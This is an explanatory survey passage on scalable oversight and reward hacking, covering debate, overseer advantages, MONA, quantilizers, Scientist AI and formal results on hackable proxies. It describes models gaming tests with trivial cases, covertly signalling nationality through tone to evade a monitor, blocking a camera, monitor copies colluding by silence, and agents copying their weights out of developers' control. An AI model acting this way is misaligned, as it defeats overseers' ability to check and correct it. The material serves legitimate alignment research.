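Leike prefers a related method called recursive reward modelling, in which people use AI help to grade a stronger model's work and developers train that model to earn good grades. This takes advantage of checking an answer being easier than finding one, whereas training a model to imitate the answers people reach with AI help doesn't. The method stops working on tasks where checking is no easier. Leike was encouraged that a model could help people find 50% more flaws in its answers even when it wasn't superhuman at the task.

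### Debate

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed having two AI systems debate before a human judge. Both systems answer the same question, then take turns making short statements that support their own answer or attack the other's. The judge picks a winner, and training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser. They hoped that telling the truth would be the best way to win, because the opponent could attack any false statement.

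The proposal illustrates this with the number of primes up to some limit. If the limit is 1,000, the correct count is 168. Suppose one debater, Alice, claims it is 170, and her opponent, Bob, objects. Alice must state how many primes lie between 1 and 500 and how many between 501 and 1,000, and her two figures must add up to 170. The true figures are 95 and 73, so at least one of hers is wrong. Bob picks a range with a wrong figure, and Alice splits that range in the same way. After about ten rounds, the dispute has narrowed to a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime.

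If Alice had said 168 and given true figures at every split, Bob would have had no false figure to pick. The judge checks only one branch of the argument and never counts the primes. With a limit of 10^100, the debate would take about 332 rounds, while a direct count would be impossible.

Complexity theory can measure how much the judge gains. A judge working alone in polynomial time can answer the questions in P, and one who checks a single debater's evidence can answer those in NP. If the debaters take turns for a number of rounds that grows polynomially with the length of the question, the judge can reach PSPACE, which contains every question a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, even if the computation takes exponentially long. An example is how to play perfectly in Go with a limit on the number of turns.

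Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved that for any problem in PSPACE, some polynomial-time judge will reach the right answer if both debaters play optimally. This works because any such problem can be written as a long formula that alternates between "there is a value such that" and "for every value". One debater, Alice, chooses the "there is" values to try to make the formula true, while the other, Bob, chooses the "for every" values to try to make it false. Once they have chosen all the values, the judge only has to check whether the formula is true.

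To confirm that a plan is harmless, a judge would have to check that every consequence is acceptable, which is too much to check. In a debate, Bob names one consequence that he says is unacceptable, and the rest of the debate is about that consequence.

The theorem lets its users choose a judge suited to the problem, but human judges have biases and gaps in their knowledge. It also assumes optimal play, which training may not produce. Karnofsky worries that an argument between two capable systems could become too hard for people to judge. The theorem can't rule this out, because it assumes the judge answers the last small question correctly.

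Later papers address two other problems with debate, the computing it demands of the debaters and the time it demands of the judge. Bob has to know how many primes each half of Alice's range contains to pick the wrong half, and finding out could take an enormous amount of computing. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) describes protocols in which the debater arguing for the right answer can expect the higher payoff even with a limit on its computing time. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that if an efficient debate can decide a question, some debate can do so while the judge looks at only O(log n) of its steps, where n is the length of the question. For a question a million symbols long, that is a fixed multiple of about 20 steps.

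### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Bob wins the debate about primes because he can tell which half is wrong. But in the obfuscated-arguments problem, Alice splits a false claim into parts so that only one part is false, and neither debater can identify it in a practical amount of time.

Leike discusses an example about testing for primes, which can be adapted to the 600-digit product from earlier. Alice claims that the number is prime. Bob runs a standard statistical test and quickly learns that it is not, but the test does not reveal its factors. Alice divides the possible divisors into 1,000 ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no divisor. One of these 1,000 claims is false, but Bob would have to factor the number to know which. If he picks a range at random, 999 times in 1,000 the judge finds that Alice's claim about it is true, and she wins with a false answer.

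Leike replies that in this case somebody could explain the statistical test to the judge, who could then accept it as evidence. He thinks the harder case is an agent with a reliable intuition that it can't justify to anyone. Suppose it writes code that works only if a certain number is prime, but can't offer any evidence that the number is prime. Leike would have the overseer throw the code away, whether the agent was right or trying to sneak in a bug. This is safe but wasteful, and the waste grows as a larger share of the agent's useful work depends on such intuitions.

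*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) changes Bob's job from identifying the false part of Alice's claim to estimating the probability that each part is true. Alice still splits her claim into parts, but she can score against Bob only by showing that one of his probabilities is off. With the 1,000 ranges, Bob can give every claim a probability of 0.999. Alice doesn't know which range contains the divisor either, so she can't show that any of his probabilities is far wrong. Yet those probabilities imply that, on average, one of her 1,000 claims is false, so her argument no longer establishes that the number is prime.

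This solves only part of the problem. Bob could give the same 0.999 to each step of a sound argument with 1,000 steps, and Alice would gain very little by correcting errors that small. The method therefore suits conclusions that still hold when each step is slightly doubtful. It doesn't suit a long proof, which one false step can ruin, or a security argument that has to cover every way into a building.

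### What the overseer can do that an employer can't

An AI developer can examine an agent in ways no employer can examine staff, because it has a complete copy of the agent's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the agent behaves. With good enough interpretability tools, the developer could look for signs that an agent's beliefs contradict its statements. Karnofsky gave that limited goal about even odds of success if transformative AI is less than a decade away. An agent that could alter its own weights might make them look safe, although he expects that to be harder than faking good behaviour. Developers could also lose their advantage by accident if they discard every model that sets off a warning and keep training new ones, because they may end up with a model whose faults the tools can't detect.

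A developer can also save an agent's exact state and run it again. If an agent approved a suspicious payment, investigators can repeat the same moment a thousand times, changing one detail each time, such as whether the agent has been told that the auditor is on holiday. This is impossible with a human suspect. But an agent that misbehaves once in 10,000 runs has a 90% chance of behaving properly in all 1,000 reruns. Rerunning the agent also doesn't recover the money, and the websites and customers in a replay are imitations, which the agent may recognise.

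The overseer can use as many copies of a model as it can pay for. If five monitors each catch half of all harmful plans and make their mistakes independently, about 3% of harmful plans get past all of them, but if they all make the same mistakes, half get past. Copies of one model are probably much closer to the second case. They might even cooperate with the agent by staying silent, if that served aims they shared with it. Karnofsky suggests using systems that differ from one another and rewarding each only for finding problems the others missed, so that a monitor that keeps quiet about a security hole can expect another to report it.

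Finally, the overseer chooses the tests and can give them without warning. To pass, an agent has to behave well whenever it might be facing a test, which could be nearly all the time. As the treacherous-turn argument showed, this advantage disappears if the agent can tell tests from real work. It also weakens if developers train the agent on the results, since the agent may learn what goes unnoticed. Karnofsky accepts this, but thinks an AI auditor as capable as the agent might be harder to fool than a person.

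The overseer keeps these advantages only while it controls where the agent runs. If an agent copied its weights to a computer its developer didn't know about, the developer could still study the original but could no longer test or stop the copy.

### Arriving in time, and deserving trust

Better tools for overseers help only if they are ready when the agent is. Suppose agents improve by one point a month on some scale of capability, and monitors reach any given level six months after agents do. The capability gap is then six points. If AI starts to speed up AI research and progress triples to three points a month, the same six-month delay leaves a gap of 18 points. A commenter on Leike's essay raised this objection, worrying that alignment work would always lag behind capabilities. The essay's partial answer is that once AI does much of the research, a company whose safety methods look inadequate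 can shift computing power to improving them. A company in a race might not do so. Karnofsky thinks his hopes are most likely to fail because people choose to move too fast, and he expects that methods that had worked on earlier systems could then stop working without any visible sign.

Overseers must also be able to trust their tools. Lean is unusual because it checks a proof equally reliably whoever or whatever wrote it. An AI monitor is a trained system much like the agent, so somebody has to check the monitor too, probably with the help of an earlier one. If each generation of monitors has a 95% chance of correctly vetting the next, a chain of ten checks has about a 60% chance of all ten being correct. To avoid relying on such a chain, Leike wants people to check samples of the work at every level, from the small tasks an AI helps them with up to the larger judgements built on those tasks.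 This works as long as people can judge the small tasks themselves and an assistant that is honest about those tasks is also honest when people combine the answers.

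## The case that designers can keep the set of plans small

An overseer who can't keep up with an agent's plans could try to give the agent fewer plans to choose from. Intelligence improves the agent's search for plans, but developers choose how to train the agent, what software it can use and when it has to stop. Researchers who hold this third position conclude that greater capability need not enlarge the set of accessible plans. For example, a model could become far better at chemistry without gaining any new way to spend its owner's money.

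### Capability and power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the general argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish a system's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change the world, and argue for focusing on limiting power. Other industries already use many of the methods they propose. Security engineers give each program only the permissions its job requires, and stock exchanges halt trading automatically when prices fall too fast.

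The agent that ran Bottleneck Labs' app business could lose at most the $350 in its account and on its card, whichever plan it chose, unless it found a way to borrow. Nobody had to list the bad purchases in advance. But the agent also had an email address, and no similar limit applies to the harm an email can do. It could have promised every customer a refund or sent the firm's passwords to a stranger. Limits work well on things people can count, like dollars, but much less well on words and software, which are ordinary tools that make many more plans possible.

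The company could have taken away the email address, but then the agent could not have answered customers. It could also have required a person to approve every action. At a minute each, reviewing the agent's 1,129 tool calls would have taken nearly 19 hours in a 24-hour run, and the reviewer would probably have stopped reading carefully long before the end. A competitor with looser limits would get more work out of the same model.

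Commercial pressure can also favour tighter limits. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, observes that employers often prefer staff who predictably follow rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. If systems that pursue a goal by any available means tend to produce expensive surprises, buyers have a reason to want more predictable ones. Grace describes "weak pseudo-agents", which make an outcome more likely without looking for new ways to bring it about. A household robot built from a huge number of if-then rules might tidy a house reliably, but it wouldn't search for strange new ways to do so.

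Narayanan and Kapoor similarly argue that badly controlled AI makes little business sense. This is probably true where the mistakes harm the buyer. Grace accepts that some mistakes will harm other people, so buyers are likely to choose systems that pursue goals more freely than is best for society.

### Services that end

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019), an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, applies the idea of limits to AI at any level of intelligence. He expects advanced AI to take the form of "comprehensive AI services". Each service performs a bounded task with bounded resources and time, and together the services could do everything people want done, including developing new services.

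Drexler's main example is translation. A translator benefits from knowledge of history, psychology and engineering, and a superintelligent one might have more of this knowledge than anyone alive. But its task ends once it has turned one text into another. If developers optimise it for quality and efficiency, any computing it uses to gain money or influence makes it worse at its job. Drexler concludes that strong optimisation for a bounded task can narrow what a system does. He also argues that the released translator doesn't need the enormous resources and learning algorithms that developers may need to build it.

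However, many narrow services may add up to a broad one. Ten services with ten possible actions each, used separately, allow 10 × 10^20 = 10^21 plans of 20 steps. If a program can call any of them at any step, it has 100 options each time and 100^20 = 10^40 plans. Some of the new plans might combine harmless parts into something harmful, as when one service finds out which employees are in debt and another writes them persuasive letters.

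Drexler replies that a collection of services need not behave like a single agent with a single aim, and that some services can check others. He admits that more study is needed on how to keep such collections from behaving like agents, and that the services could help people build dangerous agents. He also argues that general-purpose agents would offer no compelling value. Companies have since built them by giving one broadly capable model a command line, a browser and an email account. Most still give the model tasks with a defined end, as in Drexler's proposal, but the tasks are getting longer.

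Drexler expects competition to do less harm at the level of strategy. Firms and armies may hand fast tactical decisions to AI because delay puts them at a disadvantage. Strategic decisions have higher stakes and allow more time, so people can take advice from an AI system and still decide for themselves. This assumes people can evaluate the advice, which brings back the problem of recognising a harmful plan.

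### Long plans in a chaotic world

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over by playing "3-dimensional chess"* (2022), computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman give a reason why long-range planning might not be worth handing over to AI. They compare an AI system that makes its own long-range plans with people who make such plans themselves and use AI tools for short tasks. They expect extra intelligence to improve long-range plans much less than short-range ones, because the world is chaotic. The AI planner would then have only a small advantage over people with good tools.

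Weather forecasts illustrate why it is hard to plan far ahead. If small errors double every day, they grow by a factor of 1,024 in ten days. Measurements a thousand times more precise therefore extend a useful forecast by only about ten days, and measurements a million times more precise extend it by about 20. On this model, the precision a planner needs grows exponentially with how far ahead it plans.

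But a planner can often correct its course without predicting very far ahead. A sailor who can't forecast next month's wind can still cross an ocean by adjusting the sails every hour. Some resources are useful however events turn out, so an agent could gather money and computing power before knowing what it would use them for. Some harmful plans are also too short for chaos to have much effect. An agent could publish a company's customer records in an afternoon. Barak and Edelman's argument is therefore more reassuring about the risk of an AI system outmanoeuvring humanity over decades than about the risk of sudden damage.

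### Short training, short aims

Training may also not produce systems inclined to follow long-range plans. Rohin Shah, who heads AGI alignment and safety at Google DeepMind, argued this in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. He accepts that developers could easily, by accident, train an AI system to be deceptive. But he expects them to run reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward, over episodes of a week or a month at most. He predicts that, by default, the system will learn to get as much reward as it can within that time, cheating if necessary.

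Taking over the world would help mainly with much longer-term goals. Grace similarly argues that a chess player who cares most about winning her current timed game should not spend her time gathering resources to invest in better chess.

The weakness is that different aims can produce the same behaviour in training. One driver may want to deliver as many parcels as she can this week, and another as many as she can over her whole career. If both work hard through a one-week trial, the dispatcher can't tell which he has hired. Some people care about what happens a billion years from now, even though natural selection never rewarded people for it.

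Shah thinks deceptive habits could plausibly spread from short tasks to long ones, and that no one has an argument ruling this out, but he doesn't expect it by default. His prediction also depends on how companies train, which they could change. Agents can now work on one task for days or weeks, which gives companies a reason to train on longer episodes. "Whether failures in use are found and repaired in time" describes long-horizon agents that passed their limits. Even an agent that pursues only this week's reward could do a lot of damage in that time.

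### Approving one step at a time

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), on which Shah is senior author, proposes shortening the horizon on purpose through "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning scores an action by its immediate reward plus all the reward that follows, r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T. MONA replaces the later rewards with A, the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later, so the score is r₁ + A and doesn't depend on what actually happens later.

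A driver might unplug her van's tracking device on Monday, losing one point for the wasted time, and then earn ten extra points that week by marking undelivered parcels "delivered". Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the unplugging with nine points, which makes her more likely to do it again. MONA credits it with minus one point plus any points for the dispatcher's approval. He has no reason to approve, because he can't see how unplugging the device would help deliver parcels. He doesn't have to know about the fraud or be able to recognise it.

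The researchers tested MONA in three small settings where models learn to cheat under ordinary reinforcement learning. In one, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, and then code that passed them without solving the problem. The model trained with MONA scored lower under the same reward rules but did better on a hidden set of good tests. To leave room for improvement, the researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer, so a model working normally might learn differently.

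The second setting shows how hard it can be to limit how an agent uses even one narrow channel. A model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it from the rewritten text alone. By design, nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any discussion of nationality. The ordinarily trained model almost never triggered the monitor, yet it scored higher than it could have without using nationality. It had learned to signal nationality through tone, describing the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one.

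When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the ordinary model's performance fell sharply, while the MONA model's hardly changed. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without the forbidden information. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the ordinary model still conveyed nationality covertly through tone. They think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality, which weakens the experiment as evidence that monitors teach models to hide things.

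The third setting was a grid in which an agent earned a point for each block it pushed into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected a block going in. Agents that planned far enough ahead used one block to obstruct the camera and then pushed both into the hole, while agents that optimised only one step ahead did not.

MONA works only if the approval comes from the overseer's own foresight. When the researchers instead rated loan summaries by the decisions a frozen copy of the model made from them, the model under training again learned to signal nationality through their tone. Relying on foresight also limits performance. In 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that top players took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. A MONA agent would probably not learn such a move, because no human judge would approve it beforehand.

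MONA agents could still outperform people, since overseers can approve good steps that they would not have thought of. But Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend the method for the systems of early 2025 and preferred better monitoring. They thought MONA might become necessary, though not sufficient, once agents could cheat in ways that monitors missed.

Even then it would not prevent cheating within a single step. The programming model could, in one step, write code that recognised each test and printed the expected answer. Developers therefore have to keep each step small enough for an overseer to judge. A more capable agent can do more within a step, so the steps may have to shrink as agents improve, which would give the overseer more of them to approve. The agent also still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the step under review.

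### Choosing among familiar plans

A quantilizer is a system that limits how hard it searches for the best plan. Jessica Taylor developed the design at MIRI, an AI safety research institute, and published it in 2016. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises it. The system starts with a trusted distribution of plans, such as those people would make, weighted by how likely people are to make them. It ranks the plans by expected score, keeps the top fraction q and picks one of those at random. It imitates people at q = 1 and comes closer to always taking the highest-scoring plan as q approaches zero.

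The random choice limits the risk. If 100 of 100 million equally likely human plans lead to disaster, the baseline chance of disaster is one in a million. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer chooses at random from the million highest-scoring plans. In the worst case, all 100 disastrous plans are among them, and the chance of picking one is 100 in a million, or one in ten thousand. In general, expected harm is at most 1/q times the baseline. A system that always takes the highest-scoring plan has no such limit, because it is certain to cause disaster if that plan is disastrous. The overseer also doesn't have to identify the disastrous plans, so this method avoids the endless bans of the nearest-unblocked-strategy problem.

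The bound covers one choice, and risks accumulate over many. Across 1,000 independent tasks, it allows almost a 10% chance of disaster, compared with about 0.1% for people. Applying the method separately to each step of a plan is worse. If a disaster takes three particular steps, each of which people take 1% of the time, people carry out all three one time in a million. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 takes all three every time if each step scores best. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

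*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that the guarantee holds when the factors the proxy omits can only make a plan worse than its proxy score. The quantilizer's expected true score is then at least its expected proxy score minus k/q, where k is the average loss from those factors in the trusted plans. No other strategy gives a better guarantee in that case.

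The guarantee fails if the omitted factors can also do unlimited good, because good and bad effects may cancel out in the average. For instance, half of a driver's usual routes might please customers and gain the firm 100 points that the proxy misses, while the other half annoy them and lose 100. The average loss is zero, but if the annoying routes are faster, they may fill the whole top 1%, and the quantilizer would lose 100 points every time.

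Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with misleading proxies. In one, a hopping robot scored points for leaning forward, and a system trained to maximise the score leaned until it fell over. Quantilizers got better true results than the maximisers on all three tasks. Compared with plain imitation of human demonstrations, a quantilizer did substantially better at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse on the other two tasks, including a pinball game, the only task to which the guarantee applied. Part of this gap is probably because a model that learns from a limited number of demonstrations (380 for pinball) only approximates the ideal quantilizer. How to train a real quantilizer is still an open problem, according to a reply on the newsletter of the research group Forethought.

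Developers already use a related method on language models, limiting how far training can move a model from a trusted reference. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes these limits as a central defence against reward hacking. The reference is usually an earlier version of the model that learned to predict human text, and developers penalise the new version for often doing what the reference would almost never do.

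In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show why a model trained to predict what trusted people would do is a weaker safeguard than the people themselves. In a situation unlike any in its training data, a careful predictor gives some probability to actions that people would never take, because it can't rule them out. An agent can then favour those actions while staying close to the predictor. The paper proves that, with an idealised predictor, a new situation can allow an agent to get near-maximal reward while adding little to its measured distance from the predictor. More training data helps extremely slowly, because new situations keep arising.

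The same error would undermine a quantilizer. If people cause a disaster one time in a million but the copy assigns this a probability of one in a thousand, the bound on the chance of disaster at q = 0.01 rises from one in ten thousand to one in ten. Cohen, Bengio and their co-authors also trained a language model under such a limit and found that it exploited the predictor's uncertainty. The results were bad but not catastrophic. They propose a predictor that asks a person for help when it is unsure, but they could not test the idea because exact versions would take too much computing to run.

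### A system without goals

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning and a co-author of that paper, would go further and build AI that is not an agent. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts but has no goals in the world. One part generates theories that could explain the data and gives each a probability. Another part uses those theories to answer questions. If a doctor asks whether a medicine will raise a patient's blood pressure, the system returns a probability, and it has no goal that depends on whether the patient takes the medicine.

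A Scientist AI could also serve as a guardrail for other AI systems. Before an agent acts, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action does harm and block it if that probability is above some threshold. It would only need to judge the agent's plan when the agent proposes it, without having to think of the plan in advance. A predictor that considers several theories is useful here because it can block an action that looks safe under one theory but dangerous under another. However, it will also block many harmless actions when it is unsure.

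A threshold for single actions also lets small risks accumulate. If each of 1,129 tool calls had an independent 0.1% chance of doing harm, the chance of harm at some point in the run would be about 68%. The guard would also have to evaluate long sequences of actions, including those in which each step looks harmless on its own.

A predictor can become part of an agent even if nobody gives it a goal. Someone could ask it what a skilled fraudster would do next, carry out the answer, report the result and ask again. A short program could automate this loop, using whatever tools its owner gave it. Predictions can also change what they predict. For example, a published forecast that a bank will fail can start the run that makes it fail. Designers could limit who asks the questions and what software acts on the answers, but those limits apply to the people around the system, who may have reasons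 to loosen them. A small app business, for instance, would probably find an agent that answers customers overnight more useful than a Scientist AI's forecasts.

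## Whether more search finds more harmful plans

Limiting an agent's plans is worthwhile only if the excluded plans include harmful ones that the agent would otherwise choose. The five-premise argument relies on the assumption that they do, because some of the extra plans are harmful but score high on a flawed proxy. Computer scientists have worked out when a larger set of plans makes this possible. Whether more capable systems actually cheat more is a separate question, and recent experiments have produced mixed results.

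### When a proxy can be hacked

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the problem. They call a proxy hackable over a set of plans if switching from some plan π in the set to another plan π′ in the set raises the proxy and lowers the true value. In symbols, J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) while J_true(π) > J_true(π′), where J is a plan's average score. If no switch does this, the proxy is unhackable over that set.

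Suppose a delivery driver has three plans, with (proxy, true) scores of (0, 0), (3, 3) and (5, 5). Every switch that raises the proxy also raises the true value, so the proxy is unhackable. Then she thinks of a fourth plan, marking every parcel "delivered" and selling the contents, which scores (9, −4). Switching to it from any other plan raises the proxy and lowers the true value. The fourth plan therefore makes the proxy hackable, even though nobody has changed the firm's pay scheme.

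Adding plans can make a proxy hackable but can never make a hackable proxy unhackable, because any pair of plans that the proxy ranks in the wrong order stays in the set. Suppose the driver later finds a plan that scores (12, 12). If she always takes the plan with the highest proxy score, she will now deliver the parcels honestly. But the proxy is still hackable, and she may have stolen parcels for months before she found the better plan.

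A proxy can leave out something the owner values and still be unhackable. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to its owner. If the owner rewards only the attic and the bedroom, the proxy is unhackable over the eight possible choices of rooms. A higher proxy score never leaves the owner worse off, because each added point makes up for the kitchen if the robot neglects it. If the owner rewards only the attic, the proxy is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone earns a higher proxy score than cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more to the owner.

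This changes if the robot can act at random. Suppose the owner rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom, and the robot has been cleaning only the kitchen. It switches to tossing a coin each day, cleaning the attic on heads and nothing on tails. The proxy rises from 0 to 0.5, while the true value falls from 1 to 0.5. Skalse and colleagues proved that almost every proxy has this weakness over the set of all stochastic policies (rules that can choose among actions with any probabilities). Unless the true value is the same for every policy, an unhackable proxy must either rank every policy exactly as the true value does or give every policy the same score.

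The simplest version of the proof mixes the best plan with the worst. Suppose the driver's middle plan changes from (3, 3) to (3, 4), so that her three honest plans score (0, 0), (3, 4) and (5, 5). The proxy still ranks them correctly. But if she follows the best plan 70% of the time and the worst plan 30% of the time, she averages (3.5, 3.5). Switching from the middle plan to this mixture raises the proxy by half a point and lowers the true value by half a point. A mixture like this exists whenever a plan's relative position between the worst and the best is different on the proxy than on the true value.

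The result is more hopeful for a finite set of plans. As long as at least two of the plans lead to different behaviour, there is an unhackable proxy that neither scores every plan the same nor ranks the plans exactly as the true value does. For example, the driver's firm could pay nothing for the worst of her three honest plans and the same positive amount for each of the other two. A rise in her pay would then never mean a worse result. However, the theorem only proves that such a proxy exists. To find one, the firm would have to know a good deal about the true value of every plan, including those it hasn't thought of.

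The definition is also very strict. A proxy counts as hackable even if the only bad switch lowers the true value by half a point, or if no realistic search would find it. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a dishwashing robot that could solve climate change. Solving climate change would have enormous true value but score poorly on clean dishes, so switching from that plan to washing dishes would count as hacking, even though the switch is not a realistic worry. They write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". They still conclude that developers who optimise a proxy must limit either the set of policies or the optimisation, as quantilizers do.

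### Picking the best of N

Best-of-N search is a simple way to search a set of plans. An agent draws N plans at random from the set and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. An agent with more computing power can use a larger N.

Suppose each plan's proxy score is its true value plus a random error, and that the true value and the error are independent and normally distributed (the bell curve). Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) show in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that the expected true value then always rises with the proxy score. It rises by a fixed fraction of each gain in the proxy score, equal to the variance of the true value divided by the sum of the two variances. If the true value and the error both have a standard deviation of one point, that fraction is one half. The highest-scoring of 10 plans is then on average 1.1 points better than a typical plan, the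 highest-scoring of 1,000 is 2.3 points better, and the highest-scoring of 10,000 is 2.7 points better.

The proxy overstates those gains by 1.1, 2.3 and 2.7 points. So a growing gap between the proxy and the true value doesn't by itself show that more search is doing harm. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* uses "overoptimization" only when further increases in the proxy lower the true value.

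More search can lead to a harmful plan being chosen even when such plans are rare. Suppose one plan in 1,000 is an exploit that outscores every honest plan but has a true value ten points below a typical plan's. The chance of finding at least one exploit among N plans is 1 − 0.999^N.

| Plans searched | Chance of finding an exploit | Average true value if no exploits exist | Average true value if one plan in 1,000 is an exploit |
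|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 10% | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 2.3 | −5.5 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 2.7 | −10.0 |

An overseer who tested this agent with small searches would see it improve and might reasonably expect more search to help. The agent's aims and the firm's proxy are the same in every row.

Gao and colleagues measured a similar rise and fall in language models. Collecting enough human judgements would have been expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model (a model that scores answers) in place of people. They trained smaller proxy models on its judgements and then optimised answers against the proxies. The gold score rose and then fell. For best-of-N search, it followed the formula R = d(α − βd), where α and β are constants fitted to the data and d measures how far the selection has moved the model's answers from its usual ones. If α were 1 and β were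 0.2, the gold score would peak at about 1,400 candidate answers. The researchers chose the formula using searches of up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results of searches of up to 60,000.

Independent normal errors alone would never produce such a fall. Gao and colleagues think it happened mainly because heavy optimisation produced answers unlike those in the proxies' training data. For example, if longer answers are usually better in the training data, a proxy may learn to reward length and keep rewarding it even after extra length stops helping. Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so an agent could search further before the gold score fell. This supports the view that better overseers help, at least when the agent isn't trying to fool them.

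### Errors with heavy tails

What happens under very heavy search depends largely on how often the proxy makes extreme mistakes. A distribution is heavy-tailed if, as a value rises, the chance of exceeding it shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function. Height is light-tailed, so if two strangers' heights add up to four metres, both are probably tall. Wealth is heavy-tailed, so if two strangers' fortunes add up to a billion dollars, one of them probably has nearly all of it.

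A plan can get a very high proxy score because it is good and the proxy overrates it moderately, or because it is ordinary and the proxy overrates it enormously. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyses both cases for an agent that accepts only plans above some proxy score, with errors independent of true value. If the errors have light enough tails and true value has no upper limit, the average true value of the accepted plans grows without limit as the required score rises. If the errors are heavy-tailed and true values are much less so, the average eventually falls back to that of a plan chosen at random.

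In the heavy-tailed case, search ends up useless, but the plans it selects are no worse than average. They become harmful only if high scores come at the expense of true value, which breaks the assumption of independence. Such trade-offs seem common in practice. For example, a driver who spends the morning faking delivery records has less time to deliver parcels.

Keeping a model close to a trusted reference is a common safeguard, but it can also fail when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed. A model could behave exactly like the reference except for one answer in a million, to which the proxy mistakenly gives a billion points. Its average score would rise by 1,000 points. With heavy-tailed errors, the reference already produces such answers often enough that the model can produce them slightly more often with little change in its measured distance from the reference.

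Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models, with about 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, for heavy-tailed scores. The larger model's scores for 16,000 passages written by a chatbot were roughly normally distributed, which suggests light tails. Its scores for random text were ambiguous. A separate search for unusually high-scoring text found only small gains, on text the chatbot would almost never write. These results are reassuring about those two models but are little evidence about the rewards that developers use for today's agents. The researchers also warn that light-tailed scores only suggest light-tailed errors, and that real errors probably depend on true value.

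A cap on the score would prevent the heavy-tailed result, since no plan could then score a billion. Many coding agents already have such a cap because their proxy is the share of tests passed, which can't exceed 100%. But a cap doesn't prevent the harm in the table above. An exploit that passes 97% of the tests will outscore an honest program that passes 53%, however light the tails are.

### Larger agents with flawed proxies

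Experiments on reward hacking can measure how often agents cheat or how hard their cheating is to foresee. A delivery driver who leaves every parcel behind the same hedge cheats often, but her dispatcher will soon know where to look. A driver who cheats once a year, in a new way each time, might be much harder to catch. Researchers can measure frequency by counting incidents, but to measure how hard cheating is to foresee, they need to know what overseers expected beforehand, which few experiments record.

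Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, ran an early systematic test of whether stronger agents do worse on the true objective. They defined an agent's optimisation power as "the effective search space of policies the agent has access to", which is close to accessible plans. They trained agents on nine flawed proxies for the true objective across four simulated environments: road traffic, the response to a COVID outbreak, blood glucose control and the Atari game Riverraid.

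Pan and colleagues varied capability in four ways. The main one was the size of the agent's neural network, which they increased by factors of a hundred to ten thousand. They also trained agents for longer in Riverraid, gave traffic agents finer control over acceleration and gave COVID agents better information through more testing. As networks grew, the true reward fell for five of the nine proxies. For four of those five, it dropped sharply at a certain network size, and the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour. They called these drops phase transitions.

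One of the drops involved cars joining a motorway from a slip road. The agent controlled some of the cars. The designers wanted short journeys for everyone but rewarded high average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly, while larger networks stopped their cars on the slip road.

Suppose 20 cars are travelling at 30 metres a second and would slow to 27 to let one more car join. The average speed of all 21 cars is 27 if the last car merges and 28.6 if it stops instead. An agent scored on average speed therefore does better when that car stops, even though its passengers never get to work.

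This is good evidence for the threshold reading of "qualitatively harder", since extrapolating from the smaller networks would have missed the change. It is weaker evidence that overseers could not have foreseen the trick, because anyone who had worked out the averages could have predicted it. The researchers also tested three automatic detectors, which compared an agent's actions with those of a trusted agent. Across five tasks, the chance that a detector rated a random bad agent as more suspicious than a random acceptable one ranged from 45% to 89%; guessing would give 50%. Every detector scored below 60% on at least one task.

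Two of the five declines depend on a debatable choice of true reward. In the glucose task, larger networks reduced the patient's health risk but used more insulin, and the true reward was the cost of treatment. In the COVID task, larger networks kept both hospital use and average restrictions low by imposing restrictions early, but this counted against them because early restrictions could be politically unpopular. Greater capability helped in one version of Riverraid, where the proxy rewarded the agent for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks survived longer and got higher game scores, but some agents found a bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive without doing anything.

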